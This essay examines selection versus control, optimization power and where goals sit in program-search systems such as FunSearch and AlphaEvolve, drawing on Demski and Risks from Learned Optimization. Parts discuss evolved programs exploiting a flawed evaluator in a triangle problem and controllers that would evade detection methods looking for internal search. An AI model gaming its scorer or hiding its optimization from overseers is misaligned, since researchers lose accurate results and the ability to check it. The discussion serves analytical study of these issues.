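# Selection, Control and the Location of Agency in Composite AI Systems

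## Optimizers, goals and AI systems made of several parts

An optimizer is a process that reliably reaches outcomes that rank high by some standard, when most possible outcomes rank low. Natural selection and chess programs both fit this description. Some recent AI systems do too, but they are unusual because their parts do very different jobs. A large language model, trained on a vast amount of text to continue a given text, writes computer programs. Ordinary software then runs and scores those programs and selects which ones the model sees next. Such systems have produced new results in mathematics and computer science, but it is hard to say which part, if any, has the goal that the whole system appears to pursue.

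*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case, in which the researchers used FunSearch to find 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions on each axis, such that no three of the points lie in a line. The set was larger than any previously known. The model only wrote short programs, the scorer only returned numbers, and a rule only copied the better programs into the model's next prompt (the text it receives).

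It is unclear which part of this arrangement, if any, was trying to find the set. The model is an awkward candidate because its prompt held two earlier programs and an empty function to fill in, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubted that it used much context about the problem. The scorer would have returned a number for any valid program, and the copying rule contains no geometry. The researchers wanted a large set, but they did not search for it themselves. One can also say that the whole arrangement was trying, or that nothing was and "trying" is a loose word for what a good filter does.

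### Optimizers and optimization power

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Selection means generating and scoring candidates, which are options such as programs or plans. FunSearch does this and throws most of its candidates away. Control means steering a trajectory, the one sequence of states and actions that a system actually goes through, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

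Demski was responding to a narrower definition in the essay series *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through options and scores them against an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in but fails this test, since people did the optimizing when they designed it. A plant also fails, but it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, so Demski did not want to limit the word to internal search. The broad definition is also useful here because it does not specify what happens inside a system, and so does not assume where its aim is located.

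Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on optimization. It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the space of outcomes, which in the simplest case is just a count. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base two:

$$\text{optimization power}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

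If a process reaches the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and the optimization power is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, where the share is 2/8 and the optimization power is 2 bits. When outcomes are not equally likely, or form a continuum as the positions of circles do, the calculation uses probabilities instead of counts.

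Each further bit halves the target, so hitting it takes about twice as many random draws. The best of N random draws lands, on average, in about the top 1/N of the space, so ten bits take around a thousand draws and twenty bits around a million. FunSearch drew on the order of a million programs from its model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space for the eight-dimensional problem at around 3<sup>1,600</sup> possibilities, which would take more than 2,500 bits to tell apart. A million random draws from that space would have had almost no chance of success, so something must have narrowed it beforehand. The model's training on human code may have done this, as may the researchers' decision to search among short programs instead of sets of points, and the researchers thought both helped.

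The measure has limits when applied to composite systems. It depends on the baseline, so a good packing of circles is extremely improbable compared with random placement but much less so compared with the output of whatever program the model writes on a first attempt. It also ignores effort, so a thousand crude attempts and a single clever one can both score ten bits. Finally, it scores an outcome without showing how much each of the things that produced it contributed. Yudkowsky touched on this problem in discussing the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers built once but which has to optimize each game afresh.

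### Goals, agents and composite systems

A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that a system would still pursue even if circumstances changed. Describing a system as having a goal becomes useful when people can disturb the system and cannot work out its next steps, but can still predict where it will end up. Yudkowsky pointed out that it isn't useful to say a coin that always lands heads has the goal of landing heads, because "it always lands heads" already predicts everything the coin will do. Goal-directedness is the degree to which such a goal explains a system's behaviour, so a system can be only slightly goal-directed.

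An agent, in the philosophical sense, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. One way to decide whether a system is an agent is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Software developers use "agent" more loosely, for a language model that can run tools and chooses which to run. A coding agent fits the developers' definition, but that doesn't establish that it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

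The word "goal" is used just as loosely. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve*, which describes FunSearch's successor, that an evolved program's "goal" was to improve on the best construction so far within the time allowed. The program is text that a model has just written and that the system may discard right after scoring it. It may have that goal, or the word may only be shorthand for how the evaluator scores it.

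A scaffold is the software around a language model that calls it, stores its outputs and selects its next input. A composite system is any system of separable parts whose joint behaviour is under study. The parts can be models, evaluators, memories and rules, and also people if one draws the boundary to include them.

### A loop that packs circles

Circle packing makes a convenient specimen, because the problem is easy to state and many of these systems have tackled it. The task is to place *n* circles of any sizes in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Let circle *i* have radius $r_i$ and its centre at a point $p_i$ inside the square. The sum of all the $r_i$ is to be as large as possible, under two constraints:

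$$\text{distance}(p_i, \text{nearest side of the square}) \ge r_i$$

$$\text{distance}(p_i, p_j) \ge r_i + r_j \quad \text{for every other circle } j$$

The first line keeps each circle inside the square, and the second keeps the circles apart. A computer can check a packing instantly, but finding a good one is hard because a great many arrangements are not the best even though no small shift improves them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that for 26 circles, the usual test case, the best known sum was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586 and a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, raised it to 2.63598.

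Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built an unusually simple version of such a loop in about 400 lines of code. In each round, the scaffold assembles a prompt from the problem description, the full code of the best program so far, a scoreboard, and the last twelve ideas with their results. The model, acting as the proposer, writes one new idea and one complete replacement program. The scaffold runs that program on twelve values of *n*, with 120 seconds for each. An evaluator that shares no code with the program checks the constraints and adds up the radii. If the total beats that of the best program so far, the new program replaces it. Otherwise, the scaffold discards the new program and keeps a note of the idea.

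One can describe this loop at several levels, the smallest of which is a single model call. The model receives text and returns a program, and nothing carries over to the next call except what the scaffold puts into the next prompt. Systems differ in how much of the objective they include in the prompt. FunSearch's prompts held little besides code, whereas *SeaEvo* (2026) uses a prompt that casts the model as an expert mathematician, sets the task of finding the largest sum of radii for 26 circles, and includes AlphaEvolve's result of 2.635.

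The evolved program may itself run a search. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints part of a program that starts from five different layouts and puts each through simulated annealing, a method that makes random moves and accepts fewer and fewer bad ones as it goes on. The program then refines the results, computes the best radii for the final centres and keeps the best of the five. It is therefore both a candidate in the outer loop and an optimizer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, chose this arrangement for most of their work with AlphaEvolve because one slow call to the model then starts a search that needs little computation to go through millions of constructions. A line in the prompt can remove this inner search. In *SeaEvo*, the prompt specifies a program that puts each circle in a specific place, "rather than an iterative search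 algorithm".

The next level up is the whole loop, which consists of the proposer, the evaluator, the stored programs and the rule that connects them. In Sander's version, the rule is a single comparison between two totals. The loop is the lowest level at which anything persists from one round to the next.

A still wider system includes both the loop and the person who wrote the scorer. In Novikov and colleagues' division of labour, the human defines the "What?" and the system works out the "How?". Defining the "What?" involves many small decisions. According to *ThetaEvolve*, the evaluator of one open-source system allows constraint violations of up to 10<sup>-6</sup>, ShinkaEvolve's allows 10<sup>-7</sup>, and AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap at all. Strictly speaking, these tolerances, each chosen by a person, define three different problems.

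Some systems have a further level between a single model call and the whole loop. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed copying rule with a coding agent that queries a database of all past attempts, runs its own experiments and decides what to submit. The further level is a session of this agent, which can cover many model calls and several submissions. When a session ends, a new one starts with the same database but none of the earlier reasoning in its context. The agent's instructions include a target score and the statement that beating it "is what this run is for", so the objective is written both in English for the agent and in code in the evaluator.

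It is easy to credit the wrong level of a composite system. In Sander's loop, the simple starting program beat the published records for ten values of *n* in round zero, before the loop had called the model. The fourteen rounds that followed, with \$27.72 in model calls, account for at most about 0.6 of the 2.59 by which the final packings exceed those records in total, though the paper's title credits program evolution guided by a language model.

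### Why the location matters

How a system should respond to a change depends on which part has the goal. If the task changes from packing circles in a square to packing them in a rectangle, an evolved program that pursues dense packings as such should cope, though perhaps a little clumsily. A program that only executes a routine that happened to score well in squares will keep arranging circles for a square, and the loop will have to evolve a replacement once it has a new scorer. If the loop pursues only a high score and nobody updates the scorer, it will keep producing excellent packings for the wrong shape until a person notices.

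In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote the circle problem as a set of constraints and gave it to general-purpose solvers, which accept any problem in that form. To switch from a rectangle of perimeter four to the unit square, the user fixes one variable and leaves the solver unchanged. They remark that a change in the problem often requires a new set of heuristics, and they include heuristics written by language models in this. This is a remark about the field rather than a measured result, but it suggests that two programs that pack the square equally well could perform differently once the container changes.

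Some correct predictions are not evidence of a goal. In Sander's loop, the comparison in the code guarantees that the champion's score will never fall, so predicting this is no different from predicting heads for the coin that always lands heads. It is more interesting to predict that the score will rise, by steps nobody can foresee, and the comparison alone does not justify that prediction.

The other reason is repair. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the problem of finding the fewest triangles a network can contain, given the share of possible links that are present. The problem is already solved, and the answer is a known curve. They deliberately didn't tell AlphaEvolve what the problem was and asked only for 100 lists of numbers. Their evaluator turned each list into a point that should lie on or above the curve, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded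 a small area under those lines. Soon the area was smaller than that under the true curve, which no correct answer can achieve. The curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, and the evolved programs had placed their points where the lines cut off the most area.

A candidate like this, which scores well through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task, is called an evaluator exploit. Georgiev and colleagues repaired the evaluator by replacing the straight lines with ones that follow from a proven bound, and the system then converged on the right curve. Retraining the model to be more honest would have made little sense, because it had never seen the problem. If the candidate had come from a coding agent that had read the full problem statement, the evaluator would have needed the same repair, but there would also have been reason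 to ask why the agent submitted an answer to a different problem.

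## How selection and control differ

Demski's distinction between selection and control is roughly about whether a system can discard a bad option before it has effects in the world. A program-search loop, which performs selection, loses only some computing time when it discards a bad program. A thermostat, which performs control, can rewarm a room that got too cold, but the people in it have already spent an hour in the cold. Demski worked from typical examples and had no precise formal statement of the distinction.

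Simulated annealing, the method of random moves that some circle-packing programs use, is a typical selection process. It repeatedly constructs a candidate and gets a score, then outputs a single choice after many rounds. Such a process can produce any candidate in its search space directly, although it rarely has time to produce them all. It gets a score for each one it tries, though scoring may take a lot of resources. A candidate's quality doesn't depend on what the process tried earlier, and only the final output matters. The simplest case is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. A filter can't optimize very much because it acts only once. Natural selection optimizes far more by filtering repeatedly.

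A heat-seeking missile is a typical example of a controller. It has sensors that detect heat and actuators that move its fins, and it must use the sensor readings to steer. It flies exactly one path. Along the way it gets partial feedback, such as the direction of the heat source, but the full result comes only at the end, when nothing can change it. Every decision affects both how well the flight is going and which paths are still open.

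### A thermostat and a planner

The same room can illustrate both. Suppose it is at 16 degrees and its owner wants 20. A thermostat takes a reading at regular intervals and each time supplies enough heat to close half of the remaining gap:

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \frac{20 - T_k}{2}$$

The readings are 16, 18, 19 and 19.5 degrees, so the error falls from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The rule contains no list of options and no forecast. People in the room experience each of these temperatures, so a full account of the thermostat's performance would add up all the errors instead of using only the last one.

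A planner, which is a program with a simple model of the room, can heat the room by selection. In its model, ten heater settings raise the temperature by 1, 2 and so on up to 10 degrees over the same three steps. The planner simulates all ten, compares the forecasts with the 20-degree target, and picks the setting that adds 4 degrees. One simulation reaches 26 degrees, but this doesn't affect the real room because the planner adjusts the real heater only after choosing.

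Optimization power measures, in bits, how small a share of the possible outcomes is at least as good as the one reached. It is easy to calculate for the planner. One option in ten is as good as the one it chose, so it scores log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. The program contains both the options and the scoring rule, so anyone who reads it will get the same number. Demski therefore called the measure "fairly objective" for selection. It is only fairly objective because whoever wrote the planner also chose the list of options. With a hundred settings a tenth of a degree apart, the same choice would score 6.6 bits, even though the room would be at the same temperature.

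The thermostat has no list. It took one path, and 19.5 degrees is an achievement only by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison is a counterfactual, a claim about a course of events that never took place, and somebody has to choose it. An outcome at least as good as 19.5 lies between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. How rare such outcomes are depends entirely on the assumed baseline:

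| Assumed outcomes without the thermostat | Share at least as good as 19.5 | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees, equally likely | 1/20 | 4.3 bits |
| Anywhere from 16 to 26 degrees, equally likely | 1/10 | 3.3 bits |
| Exactly 16 degrees, because the heater stays off | 0 | infinite |

All three baselines are defensible. The last is perhaps the most natural, and it gives the silliest answer.

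Another difficulty is that a controller need not contain its objective. An observer may have to infer one, or simply pick one and measure against that. The number 20 appears in this thermostat's rule, but the owner may only care that the room is above 18 degrees, or that it gets warm cheaply. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a similar point about goals generally. Winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, and it is hard to tell from a player's conduct which one they have. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits. The thermostat's four readings fit "reach 20 degrees" and "reach 20 degrees, but slowly" about equally well.

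The two devices also fail in different ways. Suppose an open window cools the room by half a degree at every step. The thermostat's rule brings the room toward 19 degrees and keeps it there, because at that temperature the heat it adds equals the heat lost. This is one degree below the target, even though the thermostat has no model of windows. The planner's setting still adds its 4 degrees, but the room reaches only 18.5 degrees after three steps and then keeps cooling. In the planner's model, that setting is still the best of the ten, and its optimization power remains 3.3 bits.

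### From a bottle cap to a chess program

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system with internal search and an explicit objective, so the planner is an optimizer and the thermostat isn't. The definition depends on internal structure, so a system doesn't qualify through its behaviour alone, however effective that behaviour is. Demski examined a range of objects to show what else the definition leaves out.

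A bottle cap has essentially no sensors or actuators. It may do its job very well, but always in the same way. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the deviations the sensor detects. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but one can imagine a device with many sensors and many kinds of correction in which no single part represents the target. A plant is like a very complicated version of such a device, with no apparent stored target.

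A guided missile can come closer to meeting the definition but still fall short. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and represent its objective within that model, yet compute its steering from formulas without comparing any options. Demski wasn't sure that real missiles work this way. Only the chess program at the end of the series clearly meets the definition. It is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take back a move, and it also searches because it considers many moves before making one. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series, but didn't say where.

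A measure of "control power" could perhaps separate bottle caps from thermostats by rating caps very low and thermostats much higher, even when neither does any searching. Nobody in the discussion supplied such a measure, and a commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a bottle cap pushes back on the contents in proportion to the pressure inside, until it breaks. The cap is therefore arguably a proportional controller, one whose response is proportional to the error, as is the thermostat in the example above. If the comparison is fair, feedback alone doesn't distinguish the two. The difference may be that the thermostat has an energy supply and a separate sensor, or that its target is adjustable, but each of these would need an argument.

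*Risks from Learned Optimization* deals only with selection. One of its co-authors endorsed the distinction between selection and control in the comments and explained this choice. A selector given a very unfamiliar input will still output something that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, since a system might behave coherently across a wide range of situations without any search, and the damage comes from the behaviour. The team had wanted a distinction based purely on behaviour but hadn't found one. The open-window example counts a little against the argument, because the controller coped better there than the selector, whose plan scored well on its objective only for a room with the windows shut.

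The exchange then turned to how much a system can do without searching. The co-author expected complicated tasks to require search. Formulas might get a missile to a given target, but probably not if it also had to identify a good target and evade countermeasures. Yet AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, did well in complicated environments without any search built into them. They might have learned to search internally, though the co-author doubted it. Demski was interested in controllers that have an explicit model and an explicit objective but do no search, partly because they would be hard to catch. They wouldn't spend much computation on choosing, so a method that worked by looking for expensive internal searches would miss them. (No such method existed, as Demski noted.)

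### Criteria and counterexamples

Several features distinguish the missile from simulated annealing, and Demski considered in turn whether each could define the difference between selection and control.

Perfect feedback is a promising way to distinguish selection from control. A selection process typically gets a full evaluation of any option it tries, and its only difficulty is the number of options, whereas a controller gets feedback on its choice when it is too late to change it. This would also explain why there is a continuum between the two. If evaluation requires no resources, a process can simply check every option and output the best. As evaluation requires more resources, the process has to choose its tests more carefully. If evaluation requires infinite resources, the process must output a single untested option and try to make it a good one, which is pure control.

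But many searches run on poor feedback. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce an error that it estimates from a small sample of the data. Working out exactly how good a chess move is would take too much computation, so a chess search looks at the positions that could follow and scores them roughly. Demski regarded both as clearly selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and it does no more searching than one with a poor thermometer.

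Control can also be the right choice when search is feasible, because for simple systems control theory can give the best rule outright. If the owner only wants the room at 20 degrees as soon as possible, and the heater has a maximum output, the answer is to run it at maximum until the room gets there. Simulating a thousand irregular heating schedules would only confirm this. Search is useful when nobody can work out the answer directly, which is a separate question from how easy it is to test options.

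Demski next considered whether one choice changes the value of later choices. It doesn't in simulated annealing, because a packing of circles is as good on the second attempt as it would have been on the first, but it does in chess, because the opening moves determine which later moves exist. Demski grouped local search with simulated annealing, even though it only considers small modifications of the current candidate, because all the other options are still available and the algorithm is just restricting itself to a shorter list.

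The multi-armed bandit problem is the real counterexample. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout, and repeatedly chooses which one to play. No pull changes any machine's odds, so by this criterion the gambler is selecting. Demski still considered it a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. Trying an unfamiliar machine yields information but may lose money, so the gambler has to weigh it against playing the best machine found so far. The same machines would pose a selection problem if the casino allowed a hundred free pulls and then paid out only on one final choice.

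The two versions of the casino differ in which outcomes count. Computer scientists call an algorithm offline if only its end result counts and online if every result along the way counts. Demski thought this the best definition so far. It explains why nobody would want to train a neural network inside a website's live software, where gradient descent could make things dramatically worse for a while before improving them. It also makes it less surprising that black-box optimization, which only needs a score for each candidate, did better on some problems than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Researchers conceived reinforcement learning with online learning in mind but very often use it offline, to produce a trained agent at the end.

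Natural selection is a difficult case because Demski considered it obviously a selection process, yet it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one. Organisms live and die at every stage, and the process never ends with a final product.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion and asked why natural selection should count as selection at all. It can't produce an arbitrary genome, only modifications of existing ones. An organism's fitness depends heavily on what evolved earlier, because other organisms make up much of its environment. There is also no final output, so of the features on Demski's list, only direct feedback on each candidate is clearly present. Demski had already answered the point about modifications by treating local search as selection, but the other points are fair. One could keep the offline criterion and classify natural selection as control, but then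 the definition of selection would exclude natural selection. The classification can also change while the mechanism stays the same. Breeding is offline for a plant breeder who only wants the last variety in a series of crosses, but online for a farmer who has to eat each year's harvest.

### Two kinds of analysis

The last criterion Demski tried was the difference between inside and outside. Calling something a selection process means claiming that, internally, it has a space of options, tries them and evaluates them. The term "controller" mostly describes how effective something is, whatever goes on inside it.

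People can analyze most things as either selection or control, so the distinction doesn't sort objects into two groups. When researchers ask how well a trained network performs on new data, they view a selection process from outside and treat all of training as a single attempt. When decision theorists look for parts of a controller that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans, or imagine such parts where there are none, they turn a control problem into one that mathematical optimization can solve. Demski therefore suggested that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. One can still sort objects by which analysis is more often useful. A chess program needs both, because it is a controller when it has a real game to win and a selection process when one studies its search through possible moves.

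Demski offered this as a suggestion and said he was still somewhat confused about the whole issue. A *Risks from Learned Optimization* co-author agreed with it and connected it to a distinction in that series. Looking at a trained system as a selector shows the objective it searches with, while looking at it as a controller shows the objective its behaviour appears to serve, and the two can differ. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2026) similarly calls optimization a viewpoint that people take on a process when assuming a target makes the outcome easier to predict.

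If this is right, one should ask what calling a composite system a selector or a controller helps to predict, rather than which it "really" is. Either description may predict rather little. A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* who had studied both numerical optimization and control theory liked the distinction but doubted that it constrains what to expect from a system. A robot built on one mental strategy can emulate a robot built on another, so knowing the internal structure may not help much to predict behaviour. The reviewer found the distinction more useful for widening the range of futures one considers. The criticism seems fair when a system's inner workings are flexible enough to imitate almost anything, as a large neural network's may be. It has less force for the outer parts of a program-search loop, where the copying rule does one thing and anyone can read its code.

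### Optimizers inside optimizers

Selection and control also occur inside one another. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program. The heating planner becomes such a controller if it runs again at every step, starting from the latest reading. If an open window made the room colder than forecast, the planner would then choose a higher setting, even though its model still didn't include the open window.

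A system like this has two optimization powers, one measured by how well it finds high-value options within its model and the other by how well it does in the real world. The model's quality limits how well the search can do. Demski compared this distinction to the one between map and territory, and complained that people who confuse selection with control are often confusing the map with the territory.

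Search can also happen outside a controller, as the process that designs it. An engineer may train a neural network to control a robot by having it practise in a physics simulation, which is much cheaper than training on real robots and wearing them out. Evolution also produces controllers, but it selects them by their survival in the real world.

The nesting that matters most for program search is less obvious, and places a controller inside the search algorithm. Whatever the search is for, a good algorithm has to decide which option to evaluate next, and this is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. The inner controller's target is to find a good candidate quickly. Some algorithms do this by building a model of the search space. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, keep a statistical model of what good candidates have in common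 and draw the next ones from it. If each evaluation takes enough computing time, it can even be worth planning several tests ahead so that they reveal as much as possible. The search is then steered by a controller that itself plans by searching. Demski added that algorithms usually avoid searching thoroughly within such a model, since that search would also take a lot of computing time.

The circle-packing loop in the previous section fits this description. It is a selection process when viewed as a way to produce packings, because only the best program counts and bad ones do no harm. It is also a controller in how it uses its fourteen rounds of model calls, because a wasted round cannot be recovered. The language model does most of the steering when it reads the list of recent ideas and decides what to try next. The same model call is therefore part of both processes, and anyone asking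 what it contributes has to specify which process they mean.

Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, makes a related distinction that is useful for understanding the evolved programs themselves. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve it may be guiding its behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour for achieving it. A hacker who breaks into a secure system is predictive, and bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic are selective. Many cases are mixed, such as AlphaZero, a game-playing system that trains on the results of its own play. Douglas warns that people easily see intent where there has only been selection. They then expect the thing to generalize better than it will, or they underestimate how much optimization it contains because they see no computation happening. A program that places 26 circles at fixed coordinates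 could mislead a reader in both ways. The reader might expect it to help with 27 circles, for which it would be useless, or might see only a simple list of numbers and overlook the extensive search that may have produced it.

This distinction is also not always clear. A commenter on Douglas's essay objected to classifying gradient descent as selective, since it has no population of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available, with about as little foresight as natural selection. Others suggested that prediction is often a kind of selection inside a system, which considers hypotheses and keeps the ones that fit.

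A more useful comment described a common form of nesting, in which an inner optimizer needs few resources but is poorly grounded in reality, and an outer one needs many but is well grounded. In a company, for example, people can think up products all day, but testing them on the market is slow and expensive. In program-search loops, the evaluator is also better grounded than the language model, because it runs the program, but it doesn't always need more resources. For many mathematical problems, checking a construction takes far less time than getting the model to write one, so the loop can work even if most of the constructions are wrong.

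### Maps, boundaries and the outermost loop

Adam Shimi, a researcher who reviewed *Selection vs Control*, agreed that there was a distinction to draw but preferred not to define it in terms of control. Shimi instead separated internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, which is pushing part of the world toward a target, as in Alex Flint's account of optimizing systems. A thermostat, for example, optimizes externally without searching. Shimi also held that anything that searches optimizes externally, and therefore that internal optimization is a special case of external optimization.

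Another commenter disputed this last claim, arguing that a search always relies on some model, and if the model is wrong, the search may find excellent plans that achieve nothing outside the computer. Shimi answered that the program's own state is also part of the world. As the search runs, it reliably pushes the variables in the computer's memory toward values that score well, which is enough to make it an optimizing system. The commenter agreed that this works if the system's boundary is redrawn inside the computer, but objected that some optimizers don't push anything gradually. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)<sup>2</sup>, a program can set the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and read off x = 3, without ever improving on a first guess. Shimi suggested taking the initial state of the computer as the starting point, and the commenter replied that this state may lie entirely outside the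 set that the target belongs to. The two didn't resolve the matter, but their exchange shows that whether a program successfully optimizes something can depend on where the boundary is drawn, even when its code stays the same. The planner with the open window succeeds if the boundary is drawn around its memory but fails if it is drawn around the room.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) takes up the comparison with maps and makes it the main distinction. In its example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. One way is to use a balance scale to compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. The other way is to weigh all the rocks first, enter their masses in a spreadsheet, run the same algorithm on the list,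 and then find the winning rock in the pile. The algorithm runs on the rocks themselves in the first case and on a description of them in the second.

The two are worth doing in different situations. A map takes effort to create, but people can start on it before they know the task and use it for many tasks. They can use the same spreadsheet to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total mass. With the balance scale, they can answer only the question at hand, but fewer things can go wrong. They don't have to worry that the scale will drift out of calibration during the weighing or that someone will mix up two rocks. For the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even when the engineer's model of the system is slightly wrong, as the thermostat did with the window open.

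Wentworth argued that this is usually the right distinction to have in mind when people talk about selection and control, because counterfactuals always exist in a model. Even evolution tries only a tiny part of the space of all DNA sequences, and the rest of that space exists only in biologists' descriptions. If this is correct, the planner's 3.3 bits were less objective than they looked, because the ten settings listed in the program were simulated rooms.

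The distinction between selection and control doesn't exactly match the one between map and territory, however. Demski counts evolution as selection, yet it has no map, and its trials take place in the territory. Commenters also doubted whether the line between map and territory is sharp. A map is a physical thing too, so one could say that the only difference is whether the information is stored in the rocks or in an auxiliary system. A traveller who keeps glancing between a map on a phone and the street is using both at once. One commenter added that a mapmaker has to guess what the map will be used for, since a spreadsheet of masses doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

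Mathematical program search is unusual because the map and the territory coincide for its candidate solutions. As far as mathematics is concerned, a list of coordinates and radii is the packing itself. The warning about bad maps still applies to the evaluator. In the triangle problem that AlphaEvolve exploited, the lists of numbers were real, but the score was only a map of what the researchers wanted.

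When selection and control are nested many layers deep, a further question is which kind of optimization comes last. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) approaches this question through human goals. Economists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Ngo finds this a poor description of someone who wants to build a great cathedral. The architect has a rich idea of what the building should be like and keeps moving toward it, but may be unable to put a value on every inferior cathedral. Similarly, a rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

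Control of this sort seems to work best close to the goal. A chief executive can try to keep a company on a steady upward path, but a high-school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far away for that and first has to select among plans. A dancer selects a career, then a piece to learn, and then controls each movement during the performance. In these examples, selection is the outer loop and control is the inner one. Ngo proposes that the criteria for selection come from another control process, which would make control the outermost loop. On this account, people have conceptions of themselves, such as being a good person or a successful one, and constantly adjust their lives to maintain them, partly by choosing goals that fit and partly by ignoring evidence that doesn't.

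When someone in the discussion asked where identities come from, the answer was that new identities fit with older ones, and that the series goes back to whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past. But a history in which rewarded self-conceptions survive and others fade sounds a lot like selection again, and evolution built the reward system. Which loop is outermost seems to depend on how far back one traces the causes. The question is easier to answer for a program-search system, at least up to a point. The evaluator supplies the criterion, and a person wrote the evaluator, usually by trying a few versions and correcting the ones that went wrong, which is a control process outside the search loop.

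Another commenter on *On Goal-Models* thought that Ngo had misapplied Demski's terms. The student who selects among career plans is still a controller, because they will have only one career. On this view, selection and control are the ends of a scale, which measures the size of the generalization gap that one has to cross with a model of the world. The gap is the difference between the situation in which one evaluates an option and the one in which the option has to succeed. A dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the coach's favourite is near the selection end, because the only gap is between the coach's taste and that of the competition judges. A dancer who picks a dance before learning any has to predict much more, including their own future skill.

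This has some advantages over the criteria that Demski tried. It allows for degrees, and it handles the bandit problem reasonably well, since free pulls let the gambler learn about the machines before anything is at stake. It also classifies the heating planner differently. The planner resembles selection in that it picks the best of ten options, but it evaluates them in a model and must succeed in a room, so there is a real gap between evaluation and use. A circle-packing loop has almost no gap, because the researchers will publish the same packing that the evaluator measures. The gap returns when they want a more general program. If they score a program on twelve numbers of circles and then use it on a thirteenth, the loop could not test that case beforehand, and the program has to get it right the first time.

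## Discovery systems that select among generated programs

Program-search loops differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them repeat the same short cycle. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, describe it in a form general enough to cover the earlier systems. In round *t*, with an archive $A_t$ of programs and their scores, three things happen:

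$$S_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid A_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim q(\cdot \mid P_t, S_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = E(x_{t+1})$$

The symbol ~ means that the left side is a random draw from the right. A selection rule π draws one or more parents $S_t$ from the archive. The language model *q* receives these parents with a prompt $P_t$ and writes a new program $x_{t+1}$. The evaluator *E* runs the program and returns a score $y_{t+1}$, and the scaffold adds the program and its score to the archive. The model usually stays the same throughout.

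### One round of FunSearch

Most of these systems descend from FunSearch. Earlier researchers had paired a language model with a scorer, for instance to evolve simulated robots that travel as far as possible, but FunSearch applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. Its best-known result is a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which mathematicians call a cap set. The grid has 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, points, and lines wrap around its edges.

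People wrote most of the code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues used for this problem. A fixed routine sorts the points by priority and adds each one in turn unless it would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. The starting version gives every point a priority of zero. If the routine then takes the points in dictionary order, it keeps the 256 that use only two of the three positions on every axis. The record before FunSearch was 496. Because the routine never adds a point that would complete a line, any priority function that runs gives a valid cap set, and the model can affect only its size.

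A round starts with the choice of parents. The archive consists of several islands, which are populations that evolve separately, and the scaffold picks one at random. It groups the island's programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input, and picks cluster *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and *T* is a temperature that sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. A cluster that scores *T* points more than another has about 2.7 times its chance, and if *T* halves, the same lead gives it about 7.4 times the chance. The scaffold gradually lowers *T* as the island fills up, then resets it and starts again. Within a cluster it favours shorter programs. The rule uses only scores, lengths and the number of programs.

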